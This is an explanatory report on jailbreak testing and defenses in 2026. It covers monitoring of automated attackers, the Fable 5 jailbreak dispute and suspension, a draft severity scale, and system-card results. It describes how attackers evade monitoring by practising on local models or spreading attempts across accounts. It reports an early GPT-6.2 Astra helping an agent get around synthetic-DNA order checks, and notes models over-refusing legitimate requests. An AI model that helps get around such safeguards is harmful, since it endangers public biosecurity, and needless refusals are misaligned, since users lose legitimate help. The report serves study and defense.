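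Automated attackers are more exposed to this than a person who tries a few clever messages, because most of them need many failed attempts to find one that works. They could slow down, spread their attempts across accounts or mix them with ordinary requests, but each of these would take more time or money.

Developers have extended their monitoring with such attackers in mind. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data, which lets its staff investigate how someone developed a jailbreak, even though the change carried "real costs" with customers. OpenAI listed account-level signals and enforcement among the safeguards for GPT-5.6, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*. For Astra, OpenAI gave the systems that monitor high-risk users more context so that they can catch misuse that a single conversation might not reveal. Astra also refuses more requests from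 these accounts, so an attacker who attracts suspicion may face a harder target partway through the search.

Monitoring has less effect on attackers who make their failed attempts elsewhere. They can practice on a model that runs on their own computers, as some of the attackers described earlier do, and use only the finished attack on the product. Someone who copies a working jailbreak may make no failed attempts at all. The developer then has to detect the harmful use itself, and the attacker may need only one successful request. Monitoring can also penalize legitimate security researchers, because their probing looks much like an attacker's.

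Expert hours generally don't include these costs, because official testers work with the developer's consent.

### How a narrow jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it soon afterwards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government issued an export control directive on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models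 for everyone.

The government cited national security as grounds for the directive. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that this justified suspending access.

There is a reasonable case for such caution, whether or not officials made it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic regarded the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Nobody could be sure on June 12 how much more the technique, or a variation of it, might get the model to do.

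Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop the leading developers from releasing new models. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

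Anthropic also disputed that the finding was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had intruded only into the safety margin and exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check it by giving the other models the same task.

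Whether Fable 5's safeguards failed depends on which of these standards is used. No single method had unlocked a wide range of cyberattacks, and by Anthropic's comparison, the attacker gained nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. But the company's own list, published after the model's return, includes exploit development among the activities the classifiers are meant to block. By that standard, the exploit demonstration looks like a harmless failure. A judge in an automated search would have to apply one of these standards, and its choice could determine whether the same reply counts as a successful attack.

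Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, government experts considered even the original safeguards strong, although the government had suspended access to the model.

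To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can later raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would be level 0.

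A jailbreak's severity can change while the model's behavior stays the same. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0. A developer who wanted an automated attacker to use this scale would have to keep updating the attacker's judge on what other tools can do.

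### Tests of the autumn 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in resisting jailbreaks. The company tested the models without the classifiers that protect the finished products, using a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each model refused.

| Kind of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
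|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison favors the newer models, because the attackers had designed these prompts to break earlier ones. If a tester collected only attacks that had beaten an old model, that model would necessarily score 0%, and a new model with different weaknesses could score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low scores for its older models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had learned to do more than recognize one attacker's style. But the attackers had not designed any of the prompts to break Astra.

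A second test used attackers that could read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. They differed considerably from the attackers in Astra's training. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models here too, which is stronger evidence of progress than the results in the table. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

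Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on the company's draft scale, so this doesn't show how many less severe jailbreaks exist. The underlying model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The Gemini 4 Argon results described earlier concern prompt injection with Google's outer protections switched off, so they don't show how hard the finished product is to jailbreak.

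A new model can be less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI said it had adjusted how Astra and its smaller counterpart handle high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

SecureBio, an outside organization that studies biological risks, received early access on October 26 and found a related problem before the release. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). The versions with full production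 safeguards blocked every request throughout the assessment, so testing only those versions would have missed the drop in refusals.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings after four days, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in the same test, even without the classifiers, but repeating that test can't show how well the fix works beyond it.
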